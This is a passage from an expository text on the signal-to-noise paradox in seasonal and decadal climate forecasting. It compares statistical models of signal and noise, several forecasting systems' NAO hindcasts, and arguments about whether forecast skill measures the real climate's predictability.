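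Siegert and colleagues tried a prior that treats all parameter values in a wide range as equally likely, and found that it made correlations close to 1 or −1 especially likely. It also gave a probability of more than 0.6, before any data, that the forecasts had a lower signal-to-noise ratio than the observations. They therefore adjusted the priors by trial and error until the implied correlation had a mean of about 0.4, in keeping with earlier studies, and the forecasts were as likely as not to have the lower ratio.

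The priors still influenced the results. With a more optimistic prior, under which the most likely correlation was about 0.7, the most likely value given the data was about 0.5. With the original prior, the posterior mean was 0.42. The data reduced the difference between the estimates, but twenty winters were too few to eliminate it.

The signal-to-noise ratio in this analysis is the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise. The simple estimates were 1.73 for the observations and 0.21 for the members. The Bayesian analysis gave a probability of over 99% that the members had the lower ratio. It also gave a 99% probability that β was below 1, meaning that the members responded too weakly to the latent signal.

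Yet the total standard deviations were similar, at about 8.0 hPa for the observations and 8.3 hPa for a member. Too much noise in the members roughly made up for too little signal, as in the invented example with two total variances of 16. This combination causes what forecasters call the signal-to-noise paradox.

Two results weaken confidence in the probability of 99%. It fell to about 85% with the most pessimistic of the alternative priors about skill. Siegert and colleagues also tested their method by substituting one ensemble member for the observations. That member came from the same system as the others, so β should have been 1 and the signal-to-noise ratios equal. The analysis nevertheless gave a probability of about 95% that β was below 1, and of about 85% that the substituted member had the higher signal-to-noise ratio.

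They suggest that the members may not have been exchangeable, because GloSea5 started them on three different dates. A single test like this could also go wrong by chance. Even so, the method produced a weaker version of the main finding in a case where it should have found nothing, which is a reason to put the real probability somewhat below 99%.

The choice of NAO measure mattered much less. Siegert and colleagues first used the pressure difference between the model grid points nearest the Azores and Iceland. They repeated the analysis with observations from weather stations in Lisbon and Reykjavik, and with an index of the main pattern of pressure variation over the Atlantic. The correlation and signal-to-noise ratios were almost identical.

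The equations leave out trends and changes in the noise variance from winter to winter, which could matter. A forecast can therefore be informative only by shifting the expected value. *Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019) describes this as a view in which the ensemble mean detects a predictable signal in the magnitude of the NAO. It proposes an alternative based on regimes, which are distinct circulation patterns that the atmosphere switches between. In such a system, the predictable part may be the chance of each pattern, and a single bell curve around a shifting mean may describe the outcomes badly. Siegert and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent a distribution with two peaks, but doubt that twenty values, one per winter, could support a much more complicated model.

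### An error common to all members

Even if a forecaster had unlimited hindcasts from one system and knew all four variances and covariances exactly, the signal variance would still depend on the choice of statistical model.

Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller proposed a different model in 2009. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, explains it for forecasts and observations measured as anomalies, so the long-term averages drop out:

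*y* = *s* + ε

*x* = *s* + δ + η.

The members now respond to the signal as strongly as the observation does, but they all share an additional error, δ (delta), which takes a new value each winter and is independent of the signal and the noise. For example, a model ocean that became too warm one winter could push every member in the same wrong direction. Weigel included this error to represent overconfident ensembles, whose members lie close together around the wrong value.

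In this model, the covariance between members is Var(*s*) + Var(δ), and the covariance between a member and the observation is Var(*s*). If these covariances are 5 and 4, the shared-error model gives a signal variance of 4 and an error variance of 1. The signal-plus-noise model gives β = 5/4 and a signal variance of 4²/5 = 3.2.

Both models reproduce the data exactly, and if all the variables are normal, they imply the same joint distribution of members and observations, so even an infinitely long hindcast could not distinguish between them. They differ only in how they explain why the members resemble one another more than they resemble the observation. In the signal-plus-noise model, the members respond too strongly to the signal, whereas in the shared-error model they respond correctly but share an error.

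The squared correlation of an infinitely large ensemble's mean, multiplied by the observed variance, is 3.2 in either model. But in the shared-error model the ensemble mean approaches *s* + δ, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error δ. The system's squared skill is therefore lower than the signal's share of the observed variance. The two are equal only if the members share no error.

A statistician could also allow for both a shared error and a β other than 1. The model then has five unknowns and four known quantities, so many solutions fit equally well. The table shows three of them for an observed variance of 10.

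| β | Variance of the shared error | Signal variance | Signal's share of the observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 10 | 100% |

In every row, the covariance between members is 5 and their covariance with the observation is 4. The last row describes a perfectly predictable climate and a poor forecasting system. The first row is the solution of the signal-plus-noise model and has the smallest signal variance that fits these covariances. If the signal were smaller, β would have to be larger to keep the covariance with the observation at 4, and the covariance between members would then exceed 5 even without a shared error. In this wider family of models, squared skill is therefore a lower limit on the signal, and the only upper limit is the observed variance.

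A forecaster needs information from outside the hindcasts to choose between the rows. Weigel interprets the signal physically, as the atmosphere's expected response to slow influences such as sea surface temperatures. Good evidence that the climate model responds to these influences with the right strength would be a reason to set β to 1, but the four variances and covariances cannot provide that evidence.

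Siegert and colleagues point out that the shared-error model fails if the covariance of a member with the observation is negative, because that covariance equals the signal variance in the model. It also fails if the covariance between members is smaller than their covariance with the observation, because the shared error would then need a negative variance. In the GloSea5 estimates, for example, the covariance between members is 2.65 and their covariance with the observation is 11.55, so the shared error would need a variance of −8.9.

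The signal-plus-noise model can fit both cases because β can be negative or lie between 0 and 1. For GloSea5, adding a shared error to the model would allow any signal variance from about 50 to the observed variance of 67.

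## Why different forecasting systems yield different signals

The latent signal depends on how closely a system's forecasts vary with the observations, so two systems forecasting the same winters will generally give different signals. The systems may respond to different influences on the climate, or to the same influence with different strengths.

### Three systems and one set of observations

Suppose an index such as the winter NAO has an observed variance of 10, with independent contributions of 2 from the tropical Pacific, 1 from winds in the stratosphere, and 7 from everything else. System A responds only to the tropical Pacific, system B only to the stratospheric winds, and system C to both. Each responds as strongly as the real climate does, and each ensemble is so large that its mean contains no noise.

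A's ensemble mean is then the Pacific contribution, with a variance of 2. Its covariance with the observations is also 2, because the Pacific contribution is independent of the rest of the index. The formula for the latent signal gives 2²/2 = 2, and the correlation with the observations is 2/√(2 × 10), or 0.45. The same calculation gives the table's values for B and C.

| System | Responds to | Signal variance | Noise variance | Correlation with observations |
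|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tropical Pacific | 2 | 8 | 0.45 |
| B | Stratospheric winds | 1 | 9 | 0.32 |
| C | Both | 3 | 7 | 0.55 |

Every row has the same observations but divides them differently into signal and noise. In a winter when the Pacific contributes +2, the stratospheric winds −1 and everything else +3, the observed index is +4. For A, the signal is +2 and the noise is the remaining +2, which includes the −1 from the stratosphere that is B's whole signal. Over many winters, 1 of A's 8 units of noise variance is predictable, but a forecaster who had only A could not learn this from its hindcasts.

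Two systems can also have different signals of the same size. If the stratospheric winds contributed 2 instead of 1, A and B would have equal signal variances and equal correlations with the observations, but their ensemble means would still be unrelated. A forecaster must also compare the ensemble means with each other to find out whether two systems have the same signal.

### A weaker response to the same influence

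Now suppose that A's members respond to the tropical Pacific only half as strongly as the real climate does, with enough extra noise to keep their total variance at 10. The covariance between members falls from 2 to 0.5, and so does the variance of the model signal. The members' covariance with the observations falls from 2 to 1, so the latent signal is still 1²/0.5 = 2. The ensemble mean is half the size but has the same pattern from winter to winter, so its correlation with the observations is still 0.45.

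Two forecasting systems can have different signals because their ensemble means explain different parts of the observed variation, as with A and B, or because they explain the same part but have model signals of different sizes, as with A and a weaker version of A.

With real ensembles, the second difference can look like the first. If A has 25 members, the noise left after averaging lowers its correlation from 0.45 to 0.42. With the same number of members, the weaker version has a correlation of 0.34, because its signal is smaller relative to the noise. A forecaster who compared only these correlations might conclude that the weaker system had missed some influence on the climate.

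O'Reilly (2025), in *Signal-to-noise errors in early winter Euro-Atlantic predictions*, gives an example of systems that differ mainly in the strength of their response. He compared hindcasts of the East Atlantic pattern from 16 seasonal systems for November and December of 1993 to 2016. This is the second most important pattern of pressure variation over the North Atlantic and Europe. In early winter, El Niño tends to produce the pattern's positive phase, which brings mild, wet weather to western Europe.

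In the real climate, an El Niño index had a correlation of 0.57 with the East Atlantic pattern over those years, and of 0.44 from 1950 to 2020. In individual ensemble members, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the system. All the systems therefore responded too weakly to El Niño, but some much more so than others.

Among the systems with statistically significant skill, the strength of this response was almost unrelated to the ensemble mean's correlation with observations (r = 0.17) but closely related to the mean's correlation with the system's own members (r = 0.88). The halved response in the invented example would produce roughly this pattern. O'Reilly explains it with a simple statistical model in which El Niño is the only source of skill. In a large ensemble, the mean follows El Niño closely even if each member responds weakly. The mean's correlation with observations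 then depends on how strongly the real climate responds, and its correlation with a member depends on how strongly the member responds.

In this simple model, all the systems have the same latent signal, the influence of El Niño. That is only approximately true of the real systems. El Niño accounted for most of the skill in every system, but the simple model could not fully explain the skill of the best ones, which probably also responded to something else, as C does in the invented example.

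O'Reilly also looked for the step at which the response weakens. El Niño shifts the jet stream over the Pacific, which in turn affects the jet stream over the Atlantic. The systems reproduced the effect on the Pacific jet well, but its link to the Atlantic jet was too weak in all of them and varied widely. Most systems placed the Atlantic jet too far south, and those with a more northerly jet tended to respond more strongly to El Niño (r = 0.59). The 16 systems came from only eight forecasting centres, and some were successive versions of one another, so the correlation is suggestive but does not prove a cause. If the relationship is causal, an error in a model's average climate can change the size of its signal.

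### Three ECMWF hindcasts of the same winters

Bröcker and colleagues compared SEAS5 with two other sets of ECMWF hindcasts for the winters from 1981 to 2009. All three had 25 members, started on 1 November and predicted the same NAO index for December to February. They differed in how they represented the atmosphere and the ocean:

- SEAS5 had the finest grid, with points about 40 km apart in the atmosphere, and predicted the ocean along with the atmosphere.
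- ASF had a slightly older atmosphere model with a grid of about 80 km and no ocean model. Instead, it received the sea surface temperatures that later occurred, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.
- CSF had a similar atmosphere model to ASF but predicted the ocean, using a coarser ocean grid than SEAS5.

The table compares the results with ERA-5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The observed variance is set to 1. The first two rows come from Bröcker and colleagues, and the other two apply the correction for leftover noise to their figures.

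| | SEAS5 | ASF | CSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation with observations, 25 members | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Variance of the ensemble mean | 0.065 | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Estimated variance of the model signal | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Estimated squared correlation, infinite ensemble | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Bröcker and colleagues present the squared correlations as measures of skill. Treating them as the signal's share of the observed variance is an inference, which assumes that the expected observation rises in proportion to the ensemble mean. Under that assumption, the share is 11% for SEAS5, 29% for ASF and 23% for CSF, and would be about 21%, 43% and 40% with infinite ensembles.

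Some of the difference could easily be chance. A standard approximation for 29 independent winters gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.62 for SEAS5's correlation and 0.21 to 0.75 for ASF's. These intervals overlap so much that the table isn't enough to tell which system had the larger signal. ASF and CSF also both had far less skill over the winters of 1926–1954. Using another reconstruction, CERA-20C, as the observations changed none of the squared correlations by more than 0.01.

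If the figures are roughly right, they are surprising. ASF was given the future ocean temperatures, but its share was only slightly larger than CSF's. SEAS5 was newer than CSF and had finer grids, yet its share was about half as large. The table also shows that the variance of the ensemble mean is a poor guide to the signal in the observations. SEAS5's ensemble-mean variance was only slightly smaller than CSF's, but its squared correlation was less than half as large.

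### Seven systems and two NAO indices

A wider comparison shows how much the results depend on ensemble size and on how the NAO is defined. *An Intercomparison of Skill and Overconfidence/Underconfidence of the Wintertime North Atlantic Oscillation* (Baker, Shaffrey and colleagues, 2018) covers seven seasonal systems over the twenty winters from 1992–93 to 2011–12. Two were versions of the Met Office's GloSea5 (GA3 and GA6), and the others came from ECMWF, the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, Météo-France (two systems) and the Japan Meteorological Agency.

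The NAO was calculated in two ways. One index was the pressure difference between a point in the Azores and a point in Iceland. The other was the difference between the average pressures in two large boxes, which met at 55°N and together covered most of the North Atlantic and Europe. Five of the seven systems had significant skill with the box index, but only GA3 did with the point index.

A model can get the broad pressure pattern right but place its centres slightly too far east or west. This error affects the two-point index much more than the box index. GA3 had almost identical skill for both indices, whereas GA6, a different version of the same forecasting system, did worse on the two-point index. The signal can therefore change when a forecasting centre upgrades its model or a researcher chooses a different index.

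Ensemble sizes ranged from 10 to 51, so Baker and colleagues drew smaller subsets at random from each ensemble and recalculated the skill. For four of the five skilful systems, correlation rose with ensemble size along similar curves and might exceed 0.7 with 126 members. The ECMWF system had the largest ensemble, but its correlation seemed to level off at a lower value. Ensemble size could explain much of the difference among the other four systems, but not ECMWF's lower skill.

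The five skilful systems also tended to succeed in the same winters. When the observed NAO was strongly positive or negative, as in the winter of 2009–10, when it was very negative, most of them predicted the correct sign. Baker and colleagues conclude that the systems capture common influences on the NAO.

Two forecasting systems may share a signal, but success in the same extreme winters is weaker evidence of this than it seems. In the invented example, systems A and B have no influence in common, yet both do best in extreme winters, because an index is usually extreme when several contributions push it the same way. If the contributions are normally distributed, A predicts the correct sign in 84% of winters when the index is two standard deviations from average, and B does so in 75%. At half a standard deviation, the figures are 60% and 57%. Correlating the systems' ensemble means would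 test for a shared signal more directly.

Baker and colleagues also pooled the five skilful systems into one 126-member ensemble. For the box index, the ensemble mean correlated with the observations at 0.73, higher than any single system's mean. The ensemble's ratio of predictable components (RPC) was 3.51, so its mean correlated far better with the observations than with its own members.

Pooling systems can raise the RPC by itself, so a value this large doesn't necessarily mean that the individual systems respond much too weakly. Systems A and B each have an RPC of exactly 1, because their members respond as strongly as the real climate to the one influence they represent. If a forecaster pools equal numbers of members from both, the pooled mean contains half the Pacific contribution and half the stratospheric one. This mean has a correlation of 0.55 with the observations but only 0.27,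 on average, with the members, so the RPC is 2. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, a report on a workshop in Oxford, that a pooled ensemble can show this kind of error because its models respond differently, even if no single model has the problem. Three of the systems in the 2018 comparison had an RPC above 1.4 by themselves for the box index, so pooling was probably not the only cause of the high RPC there.

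### Different patterns in the same system

Even a single system can represent one signal well and another badly. Hodson, Sutton and Scaife (2023), in *Signal-to-noise and predictable modes of variability in winter seasonal forecasts*, looked for the North Atlantic pressure patterns that GloSea5 could predict, using 28 members for each of 28 winters between 1993 and 2021.

Some of the patterns that vary most in the ensemble mean could be noise that averaging did not remove, rather than signal. Hodson and colleagues therefore used the differences between members to estimate how much noise each pattern contained, and rescaled the patterns so that all had the same noise variance. Any pattern that still varied strongly in the ensemble mean probably contained a signal.

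For December and January, they found two main patterns. The leading one resembled the NAO and had a correlation of 0.45 with the observed NAO. It varied with Indian Ocean temperatures the previous November. Much of that relationship came from a warming trend, but some remained after they removed the trend. The other pattern resembled the Pacific–North American pattern, a chain of high and low pressure stretching from the Pacific across North America. It closely followed El Niño, with a correlation of 0.80.

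Hodson and colleagues compared the sizes of two patterns, one NAO-like and one El Niño, in the observations with their sizes in the ensemble mean, and extrapolated to an infinite ensemble. The NAO-like pattern was about three times as large in the observations, and the El Niño pattern about 1.4 times as large. These ratios are 1/β in the signal-plus-noise model, so β was about 0.3 for the NAO-like pattern and 0.7 for the El Niño pattern. Hodson and colleagues call the ratio "a joint property of the forecast model and the observations" and expect other systems to give different values. They caution that their method may not have separated the two patterns completely.

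A system with unequal responses can be less skilful than a uniformly weak one. Suppose system C responds fully to the tropical Pacific but only half as strongly as it should to the stratospheric winds. Its ensemble mean has a variance of 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 and a covariance of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 with the observations. The latent signal is 2.5²/2.25, or about 2.8, instead of 3. Halving both responses would leave it at 3. Multiplying the whole forecast by a constant cannot correct the balance between the two influences, so a forecaster would have to separate them first, as Hodson and colleagues did with the pressure patterns.

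Falkena, de Wiljes and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about SEAS5 using a different method in *Detection of interannual ensemble forecast signals over the North Atlantic and Europe*. They used 51-member hindcasts for the 36 winters that began in 1981 to 2016, and sorted each day from December to March into one of six circulation regimes. They then tested whether a regime occurred more often in the observed winters when the ensemble mean predicted that it would. The slope of observed frequency against predicted frequency is 1 if the model signal has the right size, and greater than 1 if it is too weak.

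For the NAO index the slope was 1.87, so the SEAS5 signal was only about half as large as it should have been. But for two regimes with strong westerly winds, the positive NAO and a pattern with low pressure over Scandinavia, the slopes were 0.99 and 1.14, so SEAS5 seemed to predict changes in their frequency at about the right strength.

In the negative NAO regime, high pressure over Greenland blocks the westerly winds. SEAS5's forecasts of this regime's frequency had no statistically significant relationship with its observed frequency. However, the observed frequency was significantly related to SEAS5's forecasts of the two westerly regimes, and winters tended to have more negative NAO days when the ensemble predicted fewer westerly days. Falkena and colleagues could therefore get little signal or a substantial one from the same ensemble, for the same observations, depending on which part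 of the forecast they used as the predictor.

The evidence for these regime signals is moderate. Falkena and colleagues used a method that assigned doubtful days to whichever regime was common among the other ensemble members on that date. With the ordinary method, the results for the Scandinavian pattern and the negative NAO were not significant at the 5% level. Since they tested six regimes, one or two apparent signals could also have arisen by chance.

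### Better and worse estimates of one signal

One could object that all forecasting systems share the same signal, and that these differences may arise only because some systems estimate it poorly, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too low mismeasures the actual temperature.

Ensemble size, record length, model error and the way forecasts use the ensemble explain many of the differences between systems. Small ensembles leave noise in the ensemble mean, which accounts for much of the variation in skill among the systems that Baker and colleagues compared. Short records add chance differences, which may account for much of the gap between SEAS5 and ASF. Models with a misplaced jet stream respond too weakly to El Niño. In the negative NAO result, the forecasts of the westerly regimes made better use of the information in the ensemble.

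The objection may also apply to systems A, B and C. If all three started from the same observations of the ocean and the stratosphere, A and B used them poorly, and C's signal is the better estimate. Adding C to the comparison shows that part of A's noise was predictable.

Two forecasting systems, A and B, can yield different signals even if neither has any model error. For example, A could be a perfect model given observed ocean temperatures but only average stratospheric winds, and B a perfect model given observed winds but only average ocean temperatures. A's signal is then the expected index given the ocean, and B's is the expected index given the stratosphere. Both signals are correct, but they are different quantities, so improving the models would not make them agree.

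The signals in ASF and CSF differ partly because the two systems use different information. Even a perfect version of CSF could predict only part of the winter's ocean temperatures from observations on 1 November, so its signal would be smaller than that of a perfect ASF, which was given the actual temperatures. Systems with different start dates also differ in this way, because the later one can use observations made after the earlier one began.

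Signals can also differ because the forecast quantities differ. The two-point and box versions of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) are different averages of the pressure field, so each would have its own signal even in a perfect system. Even if the real climate has a single complete signal for each quantity, forecasters must specify the quantity and the information the forecast uses before they can say whether one system estimates its signal better than another.

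## Whether the real world has a predictable signal of its own

Forecasters often describe the real climate's predictability as a property of the climate, like its average temperature. Siegert and colleagues instead define the signal in the observations relative to a particular set of forecasts. The two views partly agree, because a skilful forecast does prove something about the climate, though less than the first view would require.

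### The realist reading

Eade, Smith and colleagues stated the issue in the title of a 2014 paper, *Do seasonal-to-decadal climate predictions underestimate the predictability of the real world?* The question assumes that the real world has a predictability of its own for forecasts to underestimate. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Each observation is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, and the predictable part's share of the variance is a fixed property of the climate.
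2. The squared correlation between the ensemble mean and the observations measures that share.
3. The variance of the ensemble mean, divided by the variance of single members, measures the corresponding share in the model.
4. If the share is larger in the observations than in the model, the model underestimates how predictable the climate is.

For GloSea5, the simple estimates of these shares for an infinite ensemble are 75% in the observations and 4% in the model. The calculation inside the model is uncontroversial, apart from the need to correct for leftover noise. Researchers disagree about whether the real climate has a fixed predictable share and whether skill measures it.

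In *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply* (2020), Smith, Scaife and colleagues applied the same reasoning to decadal forecasts. They pooled 169 members from 14 forecasting systems, with new forecasts starting every year from 1960 to 2005. For each start date they averaged the winter NAO over the second to ninth years, which excluded the skill that seasonal forecasts already have in the first year.

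The mean of the raw forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with the observations, even though the members scattered widely and their mean hardly changed from one start date to the next. A forecast that repeated the latest observed eight-year average had a correlation of only 0.1. Smith and colleagues noticed that the small changes in the ensemble mean were too erratic. Consecutive eight-year averages share seven winters and should differ little, so the erratic changes were probably leftover noise. They reduced this noise by averaging each forecast with the three before it, which gave 676 members and raised the correlation to 0.79.

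The ratio of predictable components (RPC) for this larger ensemble was 11. Smith and colleagues calculated it by dividing the ensemble mean's correlation with the observations, 0.79, by the ratio of the ensemble mean's standard deviation to a single member's. That standard deviation ratio was therefore about 0.07, so the ensemble mean had only about 0.5% of a member's variance. The squared correlation was 62%, so on the realist reading, 62% of the variance was predictable in the real climate and about 0.5% in the models.

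Individual ensemble members varied about as much as the real NAO, so the models' total variance was roughly right, but their signal was about ten times too small. Averaging reduces the noise only by a factor of the square root of the number of members, so forecasters would need about 100 times as many members to make the signal as clear as it would be with a perfect model.

This could change how scientists interpret climate projections. Smith and colleagues argue that the scatter of model runs shows how predictable Europe's winters are only if the models have the right balance of signal and noise. Many scientists had concluded from that scatter that these winters were largely unpredictable over the coming decades.

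They also used the forecasts to predict rainfall. For each start date, they enlarged the ensemble-mean NAO to a realistic size and selected the 20 members whose NAO was closest to it. The mean of those members had a correlation of 0.72 with northern European rainfall, whereas the full ensemble had no significant skill. This makes the NAO forecasts more useful, but it is not separate evidence that the NAO is predictable. European rainfall follows the NAO, so if the NAO forecasts had matched the observations by luck, the rainfall forecasts would probably have matched too.

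Luck is hard to rule out with so short a record. The 46 start dates cover only 53 winters, or fewer than seven separate eight-year periods, and much of the observed variation is a single rise from the 1960s to the 1990s followed by a fall. Because the eight-year averages overlap, Smith and colleagues resampled the forecasts in blocks of five consecutive start dates. They found that a correlation this high would occur less than 1% of the time without skill. But the blocks are shorter than the eight-year averaging period, so the test may somewhat overstate the significance of the correlation.

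Seasonal forecasts provide more independent cases. *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation* (Comer, 2026) used 132 members of the Met Office's system and again found that the signal-to-noise ratio was too small given the correlation between forecasts and observations. The discrepancy was statistically significant in years with an active El Niño or La Niña, when the forecasts have more skill.

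### The argument from determinism

Siegert and colleagues, like Bröcker and colleagues, use a forecast to divide an observation into signal and noise. Weisheimer and colleagues report that specialists at the Oxford workshop had no agreed approach to the subject, and their own summary describes the signal both in this way and as a property of the real world.

A more general argument against a fixed predictable share is that the share depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone knew the complete present state of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, and every future outside influence, and could solve the exact equations of motion. If the climate is deterministic, that person could calculate next winter's NAO exactly. The expected value would equal the outcome, so the whole NAO would be signal, whereas it would all be noise to someone who knew nothing about the present state.

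Both people are forecasting the same winter, so the climate alone cannot determine how much of it is predictable. The predictable share also depends on the information each forecaster has, so any estimate of it needs to state that information.

This argument refutes the realist's first premise as it stands, but a small change repairs it, which is to take the information *I* to be all the observations available on 1 November. The signal is then E(*Y* | *I*), the expected NAO given those observations. It depends on how the real climate behaves after such a start, so it exists whether or not anyone has built a forecasting system.

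The repaired premise still involves an idealisation, because no two Novembers have the same observations and so nobody can average the winters that followed identical ones. *Predictable Components of ENSO Evolution in Real-time Multi-Model Predictions* similarly notes that the observations of El Niño are a single realisation, so nobody can tell from them how large the noise is.

Forecasters therefore compare forecasts with observations over many years and assume that the relationship between the two is stable. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) questions a related assumption, that averages over time equal averages over the possible versions of the climate. If that assumption fails, a correlation over past years may not measure a fixed property of the climate.

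### What a skilful forecast proves

Suppose the relationship is stable, and let *f* be any forecast calculated only from *I* and, optionally, random numbers unrelated to the later weather, such as those in stochastic physics. Let μ be the signal E(*Y* | *I*). In the long run, the squared correlation between *f* and *Y* cannot exceed the share of *Y*'s variance that is predictable from *I*.

The proof starts with the noise, *Y* − μ. Among cases with the same information, the noise averages to zero whatever the forecast is, so it has zero covariance with *f*. It follows that

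Cov(*f*, *Y*) = Cov(*f*, μ).

Squaring both sides and dividing by Var(*f*) × Var(*Y*) gives

Corr(*f*, *Y*)² = Corr(*f*, μ)² × Var(μ) ÷ Var(*Y*).

The last part, Var(μ) ÷ Var(*Y*), is the predictable share. A squared correlation is at most 1, so the left-hand side is at most the predictable share. The two are equal only if the forecast rises or falls in exact proportion to the signal.

This is a fact about the climate, because the proof does not assume that the forecast came from a realistic model. The forecast could come from a simple statistical formula, and even one that was reliably wrong would show that the index was predictable. Skill therefore sets a minimum for the predictable share, and a less skilful forecast from another system does not lower it. Smith and colleagues note that their formula for the RPC probably gives a lower bound, since it uses skill to estimate the predictable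 share.

But the realist's second premise is too strong, because the squared correlation between the forecast and the observed index only sets a minimum on how predictable the index is. A squared correlation of 0.38 could come from a forecast that captures the signal perfectly, for an index that is 38% predictable, or from one that has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the signal, for an index that is 76% predictable. We can't tell these cases apart from the forecast's record alone.

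The minimum also does not identify the signal itself. In the invented example of three systems, A's skill shows that at least 20% of the variance is predictable from the information all three systems share, and B's skill shows that at least 10% is. Both results are correct, even though the ensemble means of A and B are unrelated. C's skill raises the minimum to 30%, and a fourth system might raise it again.

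The minimum also depends on the long-run correlation, which twenty winters can only estimate roughly. GloSea5's correlation over those winters gives a minimum of 38%, but squaring the ends of Siegert and colleagues' 95% interval for the correlation gives a range of 4% to 46%, so the hindcasts strongly support a minimum of only about 4%. Choosing the system with the highest sample correlation from among many makes the problem worse, because chance is likely to have raised that correlation.

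Weisheimer and colleagues describe hindcasts covering 110 years, in which skill varied significantly over several decades. A correlation from the 1990s and 2000s may therefore be higher than the long-run average. The climate may also really have been easier to predict in those decades, in which case the predictable share is not fixed.

### Hindcasts that use later information

The proof requires a forecast made only from information available at the start. ASF, the ECMWF hindcast that was given the sea surface temperatures of the coming winter, did not meet this condition. Two winters with identical observations on 1 November could have had different ocean temperatures in January, and ASF would have produced different forecasts for them. Those differences could be correlated with the noise *Y* − μ, so the covariance in the first step of the proof need not be zero.

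A system given the winter's air pressure could "predict" the NAO perfectly, but this wouldn't show that the NAO was predictable in November. Sea surface temperatures pose a milder version of the same problem, because they depend partly on the weather being forecast.

The bound still applies to ASF if *I* includes the later ocean temperatures, but it is then a bound on something different, the predictability given those temperatures. The table gives the squared correlation for four hindcasts and the information each minimum refers to. All four figures come from short records.

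| Hindcast | Squared correlation | Information |
|---|---|---|
| GloSea5, 24 members | 0.38 | Observations up to early November |
| CSF, 25 members | 0.23 | Observations up to 1 November |
| ASF, 25 members | 0.29 | Observations up to 1 November and the winter's sea surface temperatures |
| Smith and colleagues, 676 members | 0.62 | Observations at the start and later outside influences |

CSF predicted the ocean itself, so its skill reflects what was predictable in November. That skill was not much lower than ASF's, and ECMWF reports that hindcasts with and without an ocean model predicted the large-scale winter circulation similarly well from 1981 to 2009. The later ocean temperatures may therefore have contributed little to ASF's skill, although ASF's correlation alone cannot show this.

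The decadal forecasts have a less obvious form of the problem, because modelling centres usually include in such hindcasts the volcanic eruptions and solar changes that followed the start date. A hindcast that starts in 1990, for example, can include the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. In slides for a climate research workshop, Smith (2020) noted that runs that did not start from the observed state reproduced the patterns of skill, and asked whether the starting conditions mainly improve the response to outside influences. If so, part of the 62% may depend on events that nobody could have foreseen.

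### Limits of predictability calculated inside a model

Forecast skill sets a minimum for how predictable the climate is, but forecasters also want to know the maximum so they can judge whether a better system is worth building. They usually calculate a maximum by assuming that the model behaves exactly like the real climate and that only the starting conditions are in error. Under this perfect-model assumption, one ensemble member takes the place of the observation, and the forecaster tests how well the other members predict it (Becker 2014).

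Compo and Sardeshmukh (2004) give a formula for the result. Let *S* be the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise. The expected correlation for an ensemble of *n* members is

*r* = *S*² ÷ √((*S*² + 1)(*S*² + 1/*n*)).

In the simple estimates for GloSea5, the members have a signal variance of 2.65 and a noise variance of about 62, so *S*² is about 0.04. The formula gives a correlation limit of 0.14 for 24 members and 0.20 for an infinite ensemble, but the actual correlation was 0.62.

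Researchers have often assumed that real forecasts cannot exceed such limits. In *Comparing the UK Met Office Climate Prediction System*, Liu (2011) discusses experiments in which a Met Office model predicted its own behaviour, and says the results should be the "absolute upper limit" on that system's ability to predict the real world consistently. This seems natural, because a model with errors should predict itself better than it predicts anything else.

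The limit is an upper bound only for forecasts of the model. The mean of an infinite ensemble is the model's expected value given the starting information, so the proof above shows that no other forecast from that information can have a higher correlation with a member. The proof does not relate the model's predictable share to the real climate's. Compo and Sardeshmukh state that model error reduces actual skill further, which is correct if *S* is the real climate's ratio. But forecasters usually take *S* from a model, and model error can make that value too small.

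Kumar, Peng and Chen studied this in *Is There a Relationship between Potential and Actual Skill?* (2014). As Siegert and colleagues explain, they used the signal-plus-noise model to show that an ensemble can predict the real system better than it predicts its own members. For an infinite ensemble, the two squared correlations are

with the observation: Var(*s*) ÷ Var(*y*)

with a member: β²Var(*s*) ÷ Var(*x*).

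In the earlier example, both total variances are 16 and the latent signal variance is 4, so the correlation with the observation is √(4/16) = 0.5. With the example's β of 0.5, the model-based limit is 0.25. If β were 1.5, the signal would contribute 9 to a member's variance and the limit would be 0.75. The actual skill is 0.5 in both cases, so the model-based limit can be too low or too high.

*Relationships between potential, attainable, and actual skill in a decadal prediction experiment* examines when a model's skill at predicting itself is a good guide to the skill attainable in reality. It derives formal relationships between the two but finds that they provide "only modest constraints" on the model's results. A correlation above the limit proves the limit wrong unless it is due to chance, but a lower correlation could occur whether or not the limit is right.

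Yashas, Saha and colleagues tested these limits in the tropics and subtropics in *Why does the signal-to-noise paradox exist in seasonal climate predictability?* (2026). They used a modified version of the US Climate Forecast System to make 52-member hindcasts of June to September rainfall, pressure and surface temperature for 1981 to 2021, starting in February of each year. In many regions, the correlation with observations exceeded the model-based limit. For rainfall, these regions included part of India.

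The method treats signal and noise as independent, but Yashas and colleagues found significant correlations between them for rainfall over large areas. Their conclusion that this violates the perfect-model framework is doubtful. The members' departures from the ensemble mean average to zero every year, so taken together they cannot be correlated with it. However, the size of the departures can be correlated with the mean, and Yashas and colleagues also use "noise" to mean the ensemble spread. If rainfall varies more in wet seasons than in dry ones, a perfect model would have a larger spread in wet seasons too. The correlation also does not explain the high skill, because the areas where it was significant did not match those where skill exceeded the limit.

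Their results on tropical storms are stronger evidence of model error. In the observations, variations lasting two to five days accounted for about 15% of the rainfall variance in the Indian region and 26% in a central Pacific region, compared with only 2% to 7% in the model. Some of the disagreement between members may therefore come from how the model produces rain, not only from the growth of small errors in the starting conditions.

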